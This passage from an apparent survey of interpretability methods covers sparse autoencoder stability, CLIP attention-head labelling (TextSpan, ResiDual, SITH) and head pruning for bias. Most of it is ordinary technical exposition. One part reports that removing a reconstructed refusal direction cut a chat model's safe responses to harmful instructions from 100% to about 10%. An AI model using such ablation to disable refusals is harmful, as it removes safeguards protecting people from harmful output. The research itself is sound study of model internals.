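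They took 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of questions paired with passages that may or may not answer them, and selected the features that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions. They then tested the same features on four other datasets: questions in the style of SQuAD, yes-or-no questions, equations with or without an undefined variable, and questions about the age of a person who might or might not be famous.

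In the later of the two layers, the best features were about 80% accurate on SQuAD. Several also did well on the equations, and a few matched an ordinary linear classifier on the SQuAD-style questions, but they did badly on the yes-or-no questions. In the abstract of another version of the paper, Heindrich and colleagues report that results outside SQuAD ranged from almost random to better than the linear classifiers. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but not on the other datasets.

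In the earlier layer, the dictionary contained good features for the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but they weren't the ones selected using the SQuAD examples. The linear classifiers, which use no dictionary, also varied a great deal between datasets. They did better than the features on SQuAD, with about 90%, but badly on the celebrities. The failures therefore have more to do with the examples an analyst uses to find a concept than with SAEs in particular.

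### Dictionaries that change from run to run

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tested how much a dictionary changes when the data stay the same. They trained SAEs on the activations of several vision models, using ImageNet's training images, and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. To compare two dictionaries, they paired each direction in one with a direction in the other so as to make the average cosine similarity of the pairs as high as possible:

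stability = max over all pairings of (1/*n*) Σ cos(*d*ᵢ, *d*′ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of directions in each dictionary, and *d*′ᵢ is the partner of *d*ᵢ. Identical dictionaries score 1 even if their directions come in a different order.

For DINOv2, a vision transformer, TopK SAEs scored only 0.542. Fel and colleagues take this to mean, as a first approximation, that half the concepts survive a new run and half are new. The average alone can't establish that, because the score would be the same if every direction had a partner with a cosine of about 0.54. Either way, a second run would give an analyst a noticeably different list of features. Fel and colleagues saw a similar trend when they changed as little as 5% or 10% of the data, but the features were also unstable when the data stayed the same, so the change in images can't explain all of the instability.

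Their remedy is to tie the dictionary to the data. They group the training activations into 32,000 clusters and require each direction to be a weighted average of the cluster centres, plus a small correction:

*D* = *WC* + Λ

*C* contains the cluster centres, the weights in each row of *W* are non-negative and sum to 1, and a limit on Λ keeps the correction small. With this constraint, stability on DINOv2 rose to 0.927. The SAE reproduced 89.3% of the activations' variance, compared with 89.5% for the ordinary TopK SAE.

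The constrained dictionaries were also better at finding known concepts. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects each and trained SAEs on DINOv2's activations for them. Single features from the constrained dictionaries identified the objects with 94.5% accuracy, compared with 81.4% for the TopK SAE.

A stable dictionary can still depend on its dataset. The cluster centres come from the model's activations on ImageNet, so a very different set of images would give different centres and probably different directions.

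### Evidence that features carry over

Other results suggest that the choice of text matters less. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) had one language model write descriptions of SAE features from examples of text that activates them. They then tested each description by having a language model use it to judge which new pieces of text would activate the feature. For a dictionary with about 131,000 features, the median score was 0.76 on text from the Pile, which is close to the SAE's training data, and 0.74 on RedPajama, another web corpus. Random descriptions scored 0.51.

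This test is stricter than looking for a pattern in ten top sentences, because the description has to predict which other texts activate the feature, even weakly. Features from an SAE with random weights scored only 0.54, so random directions do poorly on this test, whereas the BERT annotators found patterns in them.

Other tests separate trained SAEs from random ones less clearly. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with versions in which either the encoder or the decoder keeps its random weights. When each classifier could use five features, the partly random SAEs were only 3–8% worse.

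The scores from Paulo and colleagues also leave out features that are rarely or never active. On 10 million tokens of RedPajama, 15% of the features were never active and 30% were active fewer than 200 times, compared with 1% and 15% on the Pile. Some of the difference is due to passage length. These tests used passages of 256 tokens, and with passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, only 5% of the features were never active on RedPajama. In a smaller dictionary of about 16,000 features, only around 10% were rarely active, which suggested to Paulo and colleagues that the larger one had learned more features specific to its dataset.

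Similar scores on two corpora also don't show that a feature means the same thing in both. Neuron 221 had one clear pattern in the Quora questions and a different one in the Wikipedia passages, so it would have scored about the same in each on a measure of how clear the pattern was. Ruling out a change in meaning would require testing the descriptions written from the Pile against text from RedPajama.

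Galichin and colleagues tested whole dictionaries by training TopK SAEs with 65,536 features on the base versions of six language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using 2 billion tokens of general text, and then applying the SAEs to conversations. The share of variance that the SAEs failed to reproduce rose by about 5% when the input changed from general text to conversations, and by another 2–3% when the activations came from the chat version of the model. New SAEs trained on the chat models and conversations did only about 9% better than the transferred ones. The Qwen models showed almost no loss, perhaps because even their base versions were trained on many conversations.

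They conclude that tuning a model for chat mostly changes when existing features are active and creates few new ones. In the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, they separately picked the 64 features that were most active on harmful instructions compared with harmless ones. Only five features were in both sets.

### How both sets of results can be true

In the 2024 experiment with Qwen, the web dictionary reproduced 75.4% of the variance on conversations and the chat dictionary 81.2%. The gap of about six percentage points is close to the loss that Galichin and colleagues attribute to the change of text. Yet the web dictionary needed more than 32 features to represent the refusal direction better than a single feature of the chat dictionary did. Variance is averaged over all tokens, and the refusal direction matters mainly at the end of harmful requests, so a dictionary can lack a good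 feature for refusal and still reproduce nearly as much of the variance.

Galichin and colleagues also had trouble rebuilding the refusal direction. The 64 features from the chat model produced a vector whose cosine similarity to the true direction was only 0.51, so it captured about a quarter of that direction's squared length. But removing this vector from the model's activations cut the share of safe responses to harmful instructions from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true direction did. The general dictionary therefore contained what was needed to control refusal, but spread over dozens of features rather than in one that an analyst could label "refusal".

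An SAE can reconstruct activations well and still learn different features each time it is trained. Fel and colleagues' TopK SAEs reproduced nearly 90% of the variance, but their dictionaries changed from run to run. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that an SAE needs less data to reconstruct activations well than to learn the same features consistently.

Measuring the effect of the text would require training several SAEs with different seeds on each of two corpora. If dictionaries from different corpora differed no more than dictionaries from the same corpus, the text would not explain the differences. None of these experiments makes that comparison for the refusal direction.

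*FaithfulSAE* (2025) avoids an outside corpus by training SAEs on text that the language model generates itself, given only a beginning-of-text token. The aim is to match the training data to what the model has learned rather than to someone's choice of documents. But the sample still determines which features are common enough to enter the dictionary, and a model generating text this way may rarely write the kind of harmful request that its users send.

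## Labelling CLIP's attention heads from their outputs on images

A sparse autoencoder has to learn its directions from a sample of activations before anyone can label them. CLIP's heads can be labelled without this training, because its text encoder turns any phrase into a direction in the space shared by images and text. TextSpan, a method by Gandelsman and colleagues, describes an attention head with the phrases whose directions account for most of the variation in the head's outputs. It still needs a set of images to produce those outputs.

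### How TextSpan picks its descriptions

An analyst runs many images through CLIP and records what one head adds directly to the final representation of each. Projected into the shared space, each output is a vector of 768 numbers in the Large model. The text encoder turns a pool of candidate descriptions into vectors in the same space. TextSpan projects these onto the part of the space where the head's outputs lie, which shortens any description that points mostly elsewhere. It then repeats three steps:

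1. Take the dot product of every description with every output, and compute the variance of each description's dot products over the images.
2. Keep the description with the highest variance.
3. Remove that description's direction from all the outputs and all the other descriptions.

Suppose a head's outputs have two entries, colour and shape, and three images give (2, 0.5), (−2, 0.5) and (0, −1). The pool contains "red" at (1, 0), "crimson" at (0.9, 0.1) and "round" at (0, 1). Their variances are 2.67, 2.17 and 0.5, so TextSpan keeps "red". Removing the colour direction reduces "crimson" to (0, 0.1), with a variance of 0.005, while "round" still has 0.5. The second description is therefore "round", although "crimson" started with a much higher variance. Without the third step, the list would fill up with synonyms.

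The target is the set of descriptions *T* that explains the most variance,

(1/*K*) Σ ‖Proj_*T*(*c*ₖ − *c*_avg)‖²

where *c*ₖ is the head's output for image *k*, *K* is the number of images and Proj_*T* is the projection onto the directions in *T*. Finding the best directions without any restriction is a standard problem, called principal component analysis, but the solutions have no names attached. Once the directions have to come from a list of phrases, no formula gives the best set, so TextSpan picks one phrase at a time. Because it subtracts the average output, a head that added the same amount of "outdoor scene" to every picture would get no credit for it.

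The concept pool has 3,498 sentences. Gandelsman and colleagues asked ChatGPT for short, general image descriptions, then asked for more examples of patterns they found in the results, such as colours and letters. The pool therefore partly reflects their judgement of what was worth describing, and a head can't receive a label for a property the pool leaves out.

They applied TextSpan to the 64 heads in the last four layers of the Large model, because replacing the direct effects of all earlier attention blocks with averages had barely changed accuracy. Some heads had a clear theme. The first five descriptions for one head were a semicircular arch, an isosceles triangle, an oval, a rectangular object and a sphere. Another head's descriptions were five letters of the alphabet, and a third's were places from Arizona to Seoul. The images whose outputs best matched a head's top description also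 fitted that description. They also mapped which patches of an image contributed to a single description. For "Photo taken in Paris, France", these patches showed the Eiffel Tower.

### How much of the model the descriptions keep

Gandelsman and colleagues tested whether the descriptions capture what the heads do by replacing each head's output with its projection onto the directions of that head's descriptions. They also replaced everything outside the last four attention blocks with averages. ImageNet accuracy was 72.77% with 60 descriptions per head, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. Averaging the feed-forward blocks alone reduced accuracy to 74.12%, so the descriptions probably account for only about half of the drop.

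This result is weaker evidence that the descriptions fit the head than it appears. A head can write along at most 64 independent directions, and TextSpan projects the descriptions onto the space they span, so almost any 60 independent descriptions would cover nearly all of that space, whether or not they were apt. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca et al., 2025) found that the late heads of this model need 60 to 62 principal components, on average, to account for 99% of the variance in their outputs.

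Shorter lists are a harder test, and Gandelsman and colleagues tried lengths from 10 to 60. At every length, the ChatGPT sentences gave higher accuracy than the 3,498 most common English words or the same number of random vectors. A larger pool of 28,767 sentences, written to describe ImageNet's classes, gave higher accuracy than the ChatGPT sentences when lists were short, but the two pools were about equal at 60 descriptions. The choice of words therefore matters most at the top of the list, which is the part people read.

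### Why the descriptions depend on the images

The dependence on images follows from the algebra of a head. What comes next is a derivation with invented numbers, not a published experiment. For one image, let *s* be the sum of the head's input vectors, weighted by attention. Let *W* be the value-output matrix followed by the projection into the shared space. Leaving aside the rescaling by layer normalisation, the head's output is

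*y* = *sW*

If *C* is the covariance matrix of *s* over the chosen images, the covariance matrix of *y* is

*W*ᵀ*CW*

and a description with direction *t* gets the score

Var(*y* · *t*) = *t*ᵀ*W*ᵀ*CWt*

TextSpan's scores always mix *W*, which is part of the network and is the same for every image, with *C*, which depends on what the images show and where the head attends in them.

Suppose a head passes on "red" with a gain of 3 and "stripes" with a gain of 1. Variance grows with the square of the gain, so the head multiplies the variance of "red" by 9 and leaves that of "stripes" unchanged. In a collection of zebras, barcodes and pinstriped suits, "red" might have an input variance of 0.01 and "stripes" a variance of 1. The output variances are then 0.09 and 1, so TextSpan puts "stripes" first. In a collection where both have an input variance of 1, the output variances are 9 and 1, so "red"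 comes first. The head's weights are the same in both cases, but the order changes once the input variance of "red" exceeds one ninth of that of "stripes".

Properties that often occur together can also lead to a label for their combination. Suppose the input variances are 1/9 and 1, so that both outputs have a variance of 1, and the two properties have a correlation of 0.5. If the pool contains "red stripes", with a direction halfway between the other two, the variance along that direction is (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5)/2 = 1.5, which is higher than for either property alone. An analyst might conclude that the head detects red stripes, although it passes on the two properties separately.

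In the first example, TextSpan would find the other property in the second round, so changing the image collection would alter only the order of the list. A list of 60 descriptions should therefore vary less between collections than its first five entries. But a property that never varies in the chosen images has zero variance, so no list based on those images will include it, however long the list is.

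### How much heads change between image collections

The derivation proves that the labels can change, but not that they change much in practice. Basile and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They computed the principal components of every head's outputs on ImageNet and 13 other collections, including sketches, satellite images, handwritten digits and random noise. To compare a head on two collections, they paired the most similar components, giving more weight to those along which the outputs vary strongly, and combined the pairs into a score between 0 and 1.

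Heads in the first layers were almost identical across collections. The scores fell with depth, and in the last layers only a few heads per collection stood out. One whose descriptions concern the seasons stood out on satellite images and other pictures of scenery, and one that deals with numbers stood out on two collections of digits. Basile and colleagues take this as a sign that specialised heads keep their roles across very different images.

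The same results also show that the roles are least secure in the last four layers, which are the ones TextSpan labels. The clearest case is a colour head in these layers, whose descriptions include charcoal grey, sepia and amber. Its components differed greatly between ImageNet and a collection of black-and-white sketches of the same object classes. Sketches hardly vary in colour, so the entries of *C* that concern colour shrink and the head's components change, as the derivation would predict. However, the scores compare components, and a moderate change in these may leave the top descriptions unchanged.

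### One role for a whole head

TextSpan's lists don't always have a theme. The list for one head in the first labelled layer includes "A bowl", "A bottle", "Nostalgic pathways", "A laptop" and "Reflective ocean view". Another head's list combines dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies and ancient castle walls.

Gandelsman and colleagues consider three explanations for such heads. Some may not correspond to any coherent property, the pool may lack descriptions of the property a head tracks, or several heads may have a clear role only when their outputs are taken together. A larger pool would test the second explanation, and labelling groups of heads would test the third. The derivation suggests a fourth explanation, that the images hardly vary in the property the head passes on most strongly, so other properties fill the top of its list.

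Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, measured how common mixed lists are. For each head in the last four layers of six CLIP models, they took the first five TextSpan descriptions and had ChatGPT suggest one concept for the five, using a few hand-labelled heads as examples. A description counted only if three other language models all judged that it fitted the concept. In describing their method, they don't say which images the descriptions came from.

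In the Large model trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of image-text pairs, all five descriptions fitted for 21 of the 64 heads (32.8%). Four fitted for another 19 heads, and three or fewer fitted for the remaining 24. All five fitted for 25% of the heads in OpenAI's Large model and 16.7% in the smallest OpenAI model. One of the researchers checked 100 descriptions from each of three models by hand and mostly agreed with the language models. Cohen's kappa was just over 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

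Even the 32.8% may overstate how well the labels fit. Some of the concepts with full scores, such as "Subjects", "Visual" and "Descriptions", are so vague that nearly any phrase fits them, so they can easily match all five of a head's descriptions. One head of the LAION model has a full score for "Descriptions", though the list that Gandelsman and colleagues give for it begins with a quirky street performer, an antique sculptural element and a celebratory atmosphere.

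Basile and colleagues selected five descriptions for each head using only its first principal component, then compared them with the five TextSpan selected for the whole head. For the head with the letters, the two lists were nearly the same. But for 29 of the 64 heads, the similarity between the lists was within one standard deviation of the average similarity between TextSpan's list and the whole pool of descriptions. The first component accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in these layers.

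TextSpan is therefore less coarse than its critics may suppose. It returns up to 60 directions per head, each with its own description, and the map of the Eiffel Tower shows that an analyst can study one direction at a time. The labelling becomes coarse when someone reads the first few descriptions, assigns the head a single role such as "colour" or "location", and then edits the whole head.

### Side effects of removing whole heads

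Researchers have used head labels mainly in that coarse way, to choose heads to remove. The results show that the labels carry information. When Madasu and colleagues removed the heads labelled for location from one mid-sized model, its accuracy at naming the country of a photograph fell from 22.81% to 14.09%, while removing heads with unrelated labels had little effect.

Removing every head with a full score reduced accuracy on most tasks. In the LAION Large model, accuracy fell from 26.41% to 16.38% at naming countries and from 91.02% to 86.45% at recognising a hundred kinds of food. Removing the heads with the least consistent labels reduced accuracy less, to 25.66% and 90.35%, but there were only three of them, compared with 21 with a full score. Removing an equal number of random heads is a fairer comparison, and this generally did less harm than removing the consistent ones, although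 the difference was smaller in larger models.

Madasu and colleagues also tested whether the consistent heads contribute to social bias. They matched faces with 104 occupations and measured how far the gender and race of the best-matching faces departed from the intended balance. Removing the consistent heads reduced the skew for gender in all six models and for race in five, by 0.1 to 9.1 points. They conclude that the heads that matter most for accuracy also amplify bias. The bias tables compare each pruned model only with the intact one, so they can't show whether removing random heads would also have reduced the skew.

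#### Reading the labels by hand

In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested head labels as a way to correct bias. In their TextSpan baseline, a person reads each head's descriptions, decides which heads encode an unwanted attribute such as gender, and removes those heads. They ran TextSpan on ImageNet rather than on images from the tasks whose bias they wanted to correct. They also warn that people may interpret the same list of descriptions differently.

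Locate-Then-Correct (LTC) chooses heads without descriptions. It uses labelled images in which the unwanted attribute works against the right answer, such as a woman in an occupation that CLIP associates with men. For each image, LTC finds the head that contributes most to the correct class's score relative to its nearest rival's. It treats heads found more often for images that CLIP gets wrong as carriers of the bias, and those found more often for images that CLIP gets right as useful. LTC replaces the outputs of the biased heads with their averages. In the useful heads, it strengthens directions that separate the two classes, derived from GPT-4o's written list of differences between them.

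For gender, they used GenderBias-VL, a set of artificial images of men and women in 177 occupations. They chose the heads using 25 occupations and tested on the other 152. The table gives the average gap in accuracy between images of men and women, in percentage points, for the ten occupations where the intact model had the largest gaps.

| Change to CLIP | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
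| None | 74.0 | 54.7 | 67.7 |
| Removing heads chosen from TextSpan's descriptions | 42.2 | 42.7 | 57.8 |
| LTC, removing heads only | 43.9 | 43.7 | 59.5 |
| LTC, removing and strengthening random heads | 30.5 | 35.3 | 33.4 |
| LTC, complete | 10.0 | 18.0 | 27.4 |

LTC beats TextSpan by a wide margin, mostly because it also strengthens useful directions, which helps on these ten occupations even in randomly chosen heads. When both methods only remove heads, choosing them by reading TextSpan's descriptions by hand works slightly better in all three models. Yeo and colleagues also used FairFace, a set of real faces, to test how unevenly CLIP retrieves men and women for words such as "evil" and "smart". On that test, the two ways of choosing heads gave identical results for the two smaller models.

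The hand-read labels did worse on animals in unusual surroundings, such as a polar bear on grass. Removing TextSpan's heads lowered accuracy on these pictures in all three models, for example from 66.1% to 62.5% in the Large one. The removal should have narrowed the accuracy gap between usual and unusual surroundings, but the gap grew from 15.8 to 19.4 points. The heads that describe surroundings probably also help to recognise the animal.

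A description also doesn't show what the model uses a head for. In the Waterbirds benchmark, which pairs birds with land or water backgrounds, Yeo and colleagues found some heads that represent the background and others that link the background to the type of bird. Only the link needs correcting, but TextSpan's descriptions would label most of these heads as background heads. Removing them all also removes the model's representation of backgrounds.

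#### Looking for gender and age in single heads

Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, studied the LAION Large model using 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations from the FACET benchmark. They added 42 occupations and six demographic categories, such as "female" and "older", to TextSpan's general descriptions, for a pool of 3,545. If a demographic category is among a head's top 20 descriptions, they count this as evidence that the head encodes it.

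The choice of images is especially important for this use of TextSpan. People vary in gender and age in every part of FACET, so those properties have high input variance there. The derivation implies that a demographic category could be near the top of a head's list on FACET but much lower on the same head's list for a collection with few people.

They chose the heads to test by a separate calculation. For each head and occupation, they averaged the head's outputs over all photographs of that occupation and compared the average with the text for the occupation and for each demographic category. They flagged a head if its average was clearly more similar to one category than to the others and also had some similarity to the occupation. Four heads met both conditions for gender, two of them in layer 21. The published TextSpan list for one of those two already began with "A photo of a woman"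 and "A photo of a man".

The unmodified model classified 78.2% of the female doctors and 39.4% of the male doctors as nurses. Replacing the four heads' outputs with their averages over FACET reduced the figure for women to 55.3% and raised the share correctly classified as doctors from 13.4% to 29.6%. One head in the last layer was responsible for most of the change.

Across all occupations with a significant gender difference, the effect was small. Yasser and colleagues measured it with Cramér's V, which is 0 when the predicted occupation is unrelated to gender and 1 when it is perfectly associated with it. Cramér's V fell from 0.381 to 0.362, while overall accuracy rose from 64.30% to 64.72%. When they applied the same intervention to ten sets of random heads from the same layers, Cramér's V averaged 0.381.

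The random sets are a useful control but not an equal one. Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 combinations of two thresholds for how strongly a head had to lean towards a category, and kept the one that gave the lowest bias without reducing accuracy. They ran this search on the same images they used for the evaluation. They acknowledge the risk of circularity and point out that the search picked thresholds, not individual heads, but the random sets were not tuned at all.

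Removing the heads also made some results worse. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points on doctors but fell by 5.4 points on nurses. Of the 19 occupations with a significant gender difference, 11 improved, seven got worse and one stayed the same. Among craftsmen, removing the dominant head alone raised accuracy for women from 31.6% to 39.2% but lowered it for men from 41.5% to 38.6%.

For age, the same procedure found three heads, and removing them lowered Cramér's V only from 0.224 to 0.222. Among guards, the occupation with the largest age difference, the age bias grew slightly. Age may be spread over more heads than gender, or the procedure may be worse at finding it. The dominant gender head was also one of the three age heads, and removing it reduced the gender bias among doctors but increased the age bias among guards. Yasser and colleagues attribute this to a limitation of their method, which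 removes everything a head contributes and not just the demographic part.

### Editing directions inside a head

Basile and colleagues developed ResiDual, a method for changing part of an attention head's output and leaving the rest alone. It subtracts the head's average output, splits the remainder into principal components, multiplies each component by its own weight, and adds the components up again. A weight of 0 removes a component, and a weight of 2 doubles it. They computed the components from 80,000 ImageNet photographs and learned the weights from labelled images for the task in question.

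They tested it on ten image classification datasets with CLIP and BLIP, a similar model of images and text. The table compares weights for whole heads with weights for the components inside them. The version of ResiDual in the table changes only attention heads and keeps the components that account for 90% of the variance.

| Average accuracy on ten datasets | OpenCLIP Large | BLIP Large |
|---|---|---|
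| Unchanged model | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| One learned weight per head | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| One learned weight per component (ResiDual) | 0.91 | 0.86 |

Whole heads have some use as units, since one weight per head already brings a large gain. Weights inside the heads bring a further gain, largest for photographs of traffic signs, where the OpenCLIP model's accuracy rose from 0.75 to 0.92. Part of this further gain may come from having more adjustable weights, about 13,200 compared with 384. But the number of weights can't explain all of it, because a linear transformation of the model's final output, with 590,000 adjustable weights, reached only 0.75 on photographs of house numbers, compared with 0.85 for ResiDual.

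ResiDual works at a finer level than a method that edits whole heads, but it still relies on activations throughout. Its components are the directions of greatest variation in *W*ᵀ*CW*, the same matrix that determines TextSpan's scores, so using a different collection of images can change both the components and the scores.

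## Labelling directions inside a head from its weights

SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), by Gentile and colleagues, splits each attention head into 64 directions found in the head's weights and describes each direction with a short list of phrases. It works from weights to avoid dataset dependence, so it never computes *C*, the covariance matrix that makes the results of TextSpan and ResiDual depend on the images. It describes directions instead of whole heads to make the labels less coarse.

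SITH folds the layer normalisation into the head's weights, multiplies the value and output weights together, and splits the product into directions. It then moves each direction into CLIP's shared space and searches for phrases that add up to it. The method requires no training and uses images only to compute an average that corrects the directions' position in the shared space.

### Folding in the layer normalisation

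Before a head receives a vector from the residual stream, layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned constant. To find directions in the stream itself, an analyst has to build these operations into the weights.

The learned scale is the easiest to move. Multiplying entry 7 of the input by 1.5 has the same effect as multiplying row 7 of the weights by 1.5, so the folded weights are

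*W*′ = diag(*w*) *W*

where *w* is the list of scales. The learned constants go into the head's bias terms. Because the shares in each row of the attention pattern add up to 1, a constant in the value vectors adds the same vector to the head's output for every image. It can't help to tell pictures apart, and W_VO doesn't include it.

Layer normalisation subtracts the input's average, and this step can also be moved into the weights. Suppose the input is (5, 1, 0) and one column of the value weights is (4, 1, 1). Subtracting the input's average of 2 leaves (3, −1, −2), whose dot product with the column is 12 − 1 − 2 = 9. Subtracting the column's average from the column instead leaves (2, −1, −1), whose dot product with the original input is 10 − 1 − 0 = 9.

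Gentile and colleagues also subtract the average from each row of the output weights, so that the entries of any vector the head writes sum to zero. This loses no information that the model could use, because each later block and the final projection begin with a layer normalisation that would remove the average anyway. They leave out the normalisation's division by the standard deviation because it doesn't affect a vector's direction.

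### Why SITH analyzes the product

The value weights W_V turn a vector of 1,024 numbers into 64 internal numbers, and the output weights W_O turn those 64 back into a vector of 1,024. An analyst might be tempted to label the 64 internal numbers one by one, like neurons. But many different sets of internal numbers give the same head. For any invertible 64 by 64 matrix *R*,

(W_V *R*)(*R*⁻¹ W_O) = W_V W_O

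Replacing W_V with W_V *R* and W_O with *R*⁻¹ W_O, where *R* is an invertible matrix, changes the head's value vectors but leaves its output the same for every image. The attention pattern doesn't change either, because it depends on the query and key weights.

Suppose a head has only two internal numbers. One measures redness, which W_O multiplies by 3, and the other measures roundness, which W_O leaves unchanged. If *R* has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the second number becomes redness plus roundness. The new output weights subtract the extra redness, so a redness of 2 and a roundness of 5 still produce an output of (6, 5). Someone labelling the internal numbers would describe the two versions differently, even though they produce the same outputs.

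Neurons in a feed-forward block have less of this problem, because the block applies a non-linear function to each neuron separately, and mixing the neurons before that function would change the result. A head has no such function between its value and output weights. Their product, W_VO, stays the same under every change of basis between them, so SITH starts from that product.

### Singular value decomposition

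Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions that a matrix amplifies most. For example, a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) could turn values of redness and roundness into new values of each. Its entries are hard to summarise because redness and roundness each affect both outputs. Among input vectors of length 1, (0.71, 0.71), which is equal parts redness and roundness, gives the longest output, (2.12, 2.12), with a length of 3. The input at right angles to it, (0.71, −0.71), comes out unchanged. The matrix therefore triples the sum of redness and roundness and preserves the difference between them.

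For a head, the decomposition is

W_VO = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + σ₆₄*u*₆₄*v*₆₄ᵀ

Each *u*ᵢ is a reading direction, each *v*ᵢ is a writing direction, and each singular value σᵢ is a gain, which is never negative. All the directions have length 1. The reading directions are at right angles to each other, and so are the writing directions. Applied to one input vector *x*, the formula becomes

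*x* W_VO = Σ σᵢ (*x* · *u*ᵢ) *v*ᵢ

For each pair, the head measures how much of *u*ᵢ the input contains, multiplies this by σᵢ and writes the result along *v*ᵢ.

Each term σᵢ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ is a rank-one matrix, so it can write along only one direction. In the small example, the term for the common part has two rows of (1.5, 1.5), and the term for the difference has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Their sum has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The reading and writing directions are the same here because the matrix is symmetric, but in CLIP they usually differ. For example, the strongest pair in one colour head has a reading direction labelled "yellowish" and a writing direction labelled "red".

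Because W_VO has rank 64 in the Large model, SITH finds 64 pairs per head. With 16 heads in each of the last four layers, that makes 4,096 pairs. Gentile and colleagues focus on the writing directions because these directly affect the final image representation.

They order the pairs by singular value and treat the first few as the head's main functions. They base this on the Eckart–Young theorem, which implies that the *k* terms with the largest singular values add up to the best rank-*k* approximation of the matrix, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. Keeping only the first term of the small example leaves four errors of 0.5, so the squared differences add up to 1, and no other rank-one matrix gives a smaller total.

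SVD is closely related to the principal components that ResiDual uses. Suppose a head's inputs varied equally and independently in all directions, so that *C* was the identity matrix. The covariance of its outputs in the residual stream would then be

W_VOᵀ W_VO = *V*Σ²*V*ᵀ

and the principal components would be exactly the writing directions, with variances σᵢ². Real inputs don't vary equally, so the two methods can rank directions differently. For the head that passed on "red" with a gain of 3 and "stripes" with a gain of 1, TextSpan put "stripes" first in a collection of zebras and barcodes. SITH would put "red" first whatever the pictures. A singular value shows how strongly the head passes something on when its input contains it, but not how often the input does.

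SVD can also split other parts of a transformer, such as its feed-forward blocks. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* applies it to their weights, pairing a "detector" of input patterns with an "effector" that carries the output's meaning. For both heads and feed-forward blocks, repeating SVD on the same weights gives the same result, apart from a few ambiguities such as the sign of each pair, unlike training a new sparse autoencoder.

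### Moving a direction into the shared space

A writing direction is a vector in the residual stream, where it can't be compared with text. SITH therefore treats it as if it were the final state of the class token. It applies CLIP's final layer normalisation (LN) and final projection W_p, then scales the result to length 1:

*ṽ* = norm(LN(*v*) W_p)

This is easiest to justify for the last attention block, since the model learned W_p for the stream after all the layers. For directions from earlier layers, Gentile and colleagues expect an approximation error, because later layers change the stream. They expect a larger error for reading directions, which describe a layer's input rather than its output.

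SITH then corrects for the offset between image vectors and text vectors by subtracting the average image vector μ_img from the direction and the average text vector μ_txt from each concept:

*v̂* = norm(*ṽ* − μ_img)

*γ̂* = norm(*γ* − μ_txt)

*γ* is the text encoder's vector for a concept, scaled to length 1. The image average comes from CC12M, a large public collection, and the text average from the concept pool.

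Suppose vectors in the shared space have only two entries, and images average (0.8, 0) because they all have a large first entry. A direction that stands for redness is at (0.8, 0.6), and the pool contains "photograph" at (1, 0) and "red" at (0, 1). Without centring, the direction's similarity is 0.8 to "photograph" and 0.6 to "red", so its label would be "photograph", a word that fits every image equally well. Subtracting the image average from the direction leaves (0, 0.6), or (0, 1) after rescaling to length 1. Subtracting the text average, (0.5, 0.5), and rescaling moves "red" to (−0.71, 0.71) and "photograph" to (0.71, −0.71). The direction's similarity is now 0.71 to "red" and −0.71 to "photograph", so its label is "red".

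The correction works perfectly in this example because the direction is offset by exactly as much as the average image. A real writing direction may be offset by a different amount, because it belongs to one head, while the image average comes from finished representations, which sum contributions from every layer. Subtracting the full average could therefore correct too much or too little.

### Three ways to name a direction

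The simplest way to label a direction is to list the concepts with the highest cosine similarity to it. Earlier work used these nearest neighbours to label the singular vectors of language models. Gentile and colleagues object that the list often misses part of the meaning, especially if the pool of concepts has no exact match. A direction for "a red apple" might be labelled only "apple" or only "red".

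Suppose the centred space has three entries, for redness, for the shape of an apple and for some unrelated property. The direction is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the pool contains three concepts:

| Concept | Vector | Similarity to the direction |
|---|---|---|
| apple | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| fruit | (0.54, 0.72, 0.44) | 0.86 |
| red | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |

The vector for "apple" includes some redness because apples are often red. The two nearest concepts are "apple" and "fruit", so a two-word label leaves out the colour.

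#### Matching pursuit

A better label would be a set of concepts that add up to the direction. SITH therefore looks for a list of coefficients *c*, one for each concept in the pool, that solves

min ‖*c*‖₀ subject to ‖*v̂* − Γ̂ᵀ*c*‖² ≤ ε and *c* ≥ 0

Γ̂ is the table of centred concept vectors, ‖*c*‖₀ is the number of nonzero coefficients, and ε is the largest acceptable error. The coefficients can't be negative, so a label lists what a direction contains and never takes the form "fruit minus apple".

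Trying every combination is out of the question. The pool that Gentile and colleagues use has about 1.35 million entries, which gives roughly 4 × 10²⁸ possible sets of five. Matching pursuit, a standard method for problems of this kind, picks one concept at a time. *Head Pursuit* (2025) uses a variant of it to study how attention heads specialise in generative transformers. The version on which SITH builds, non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit (NNOMP), keeps track of the residual, the part of the direction that the chosen concepts don't yet explain. At the start, the residual is the whole direction. NNOMP then repeats four steps:

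1. Find the concept whose vector has the largest dot product with the residual.
2. Add it to the chosen set.
3. Recalculate the coefficients of all chosen concepts so that their sum comes as close as possible to the direction, without letting any coefficient become negative.
4. Subtract this sum from the direction to get the new residual.

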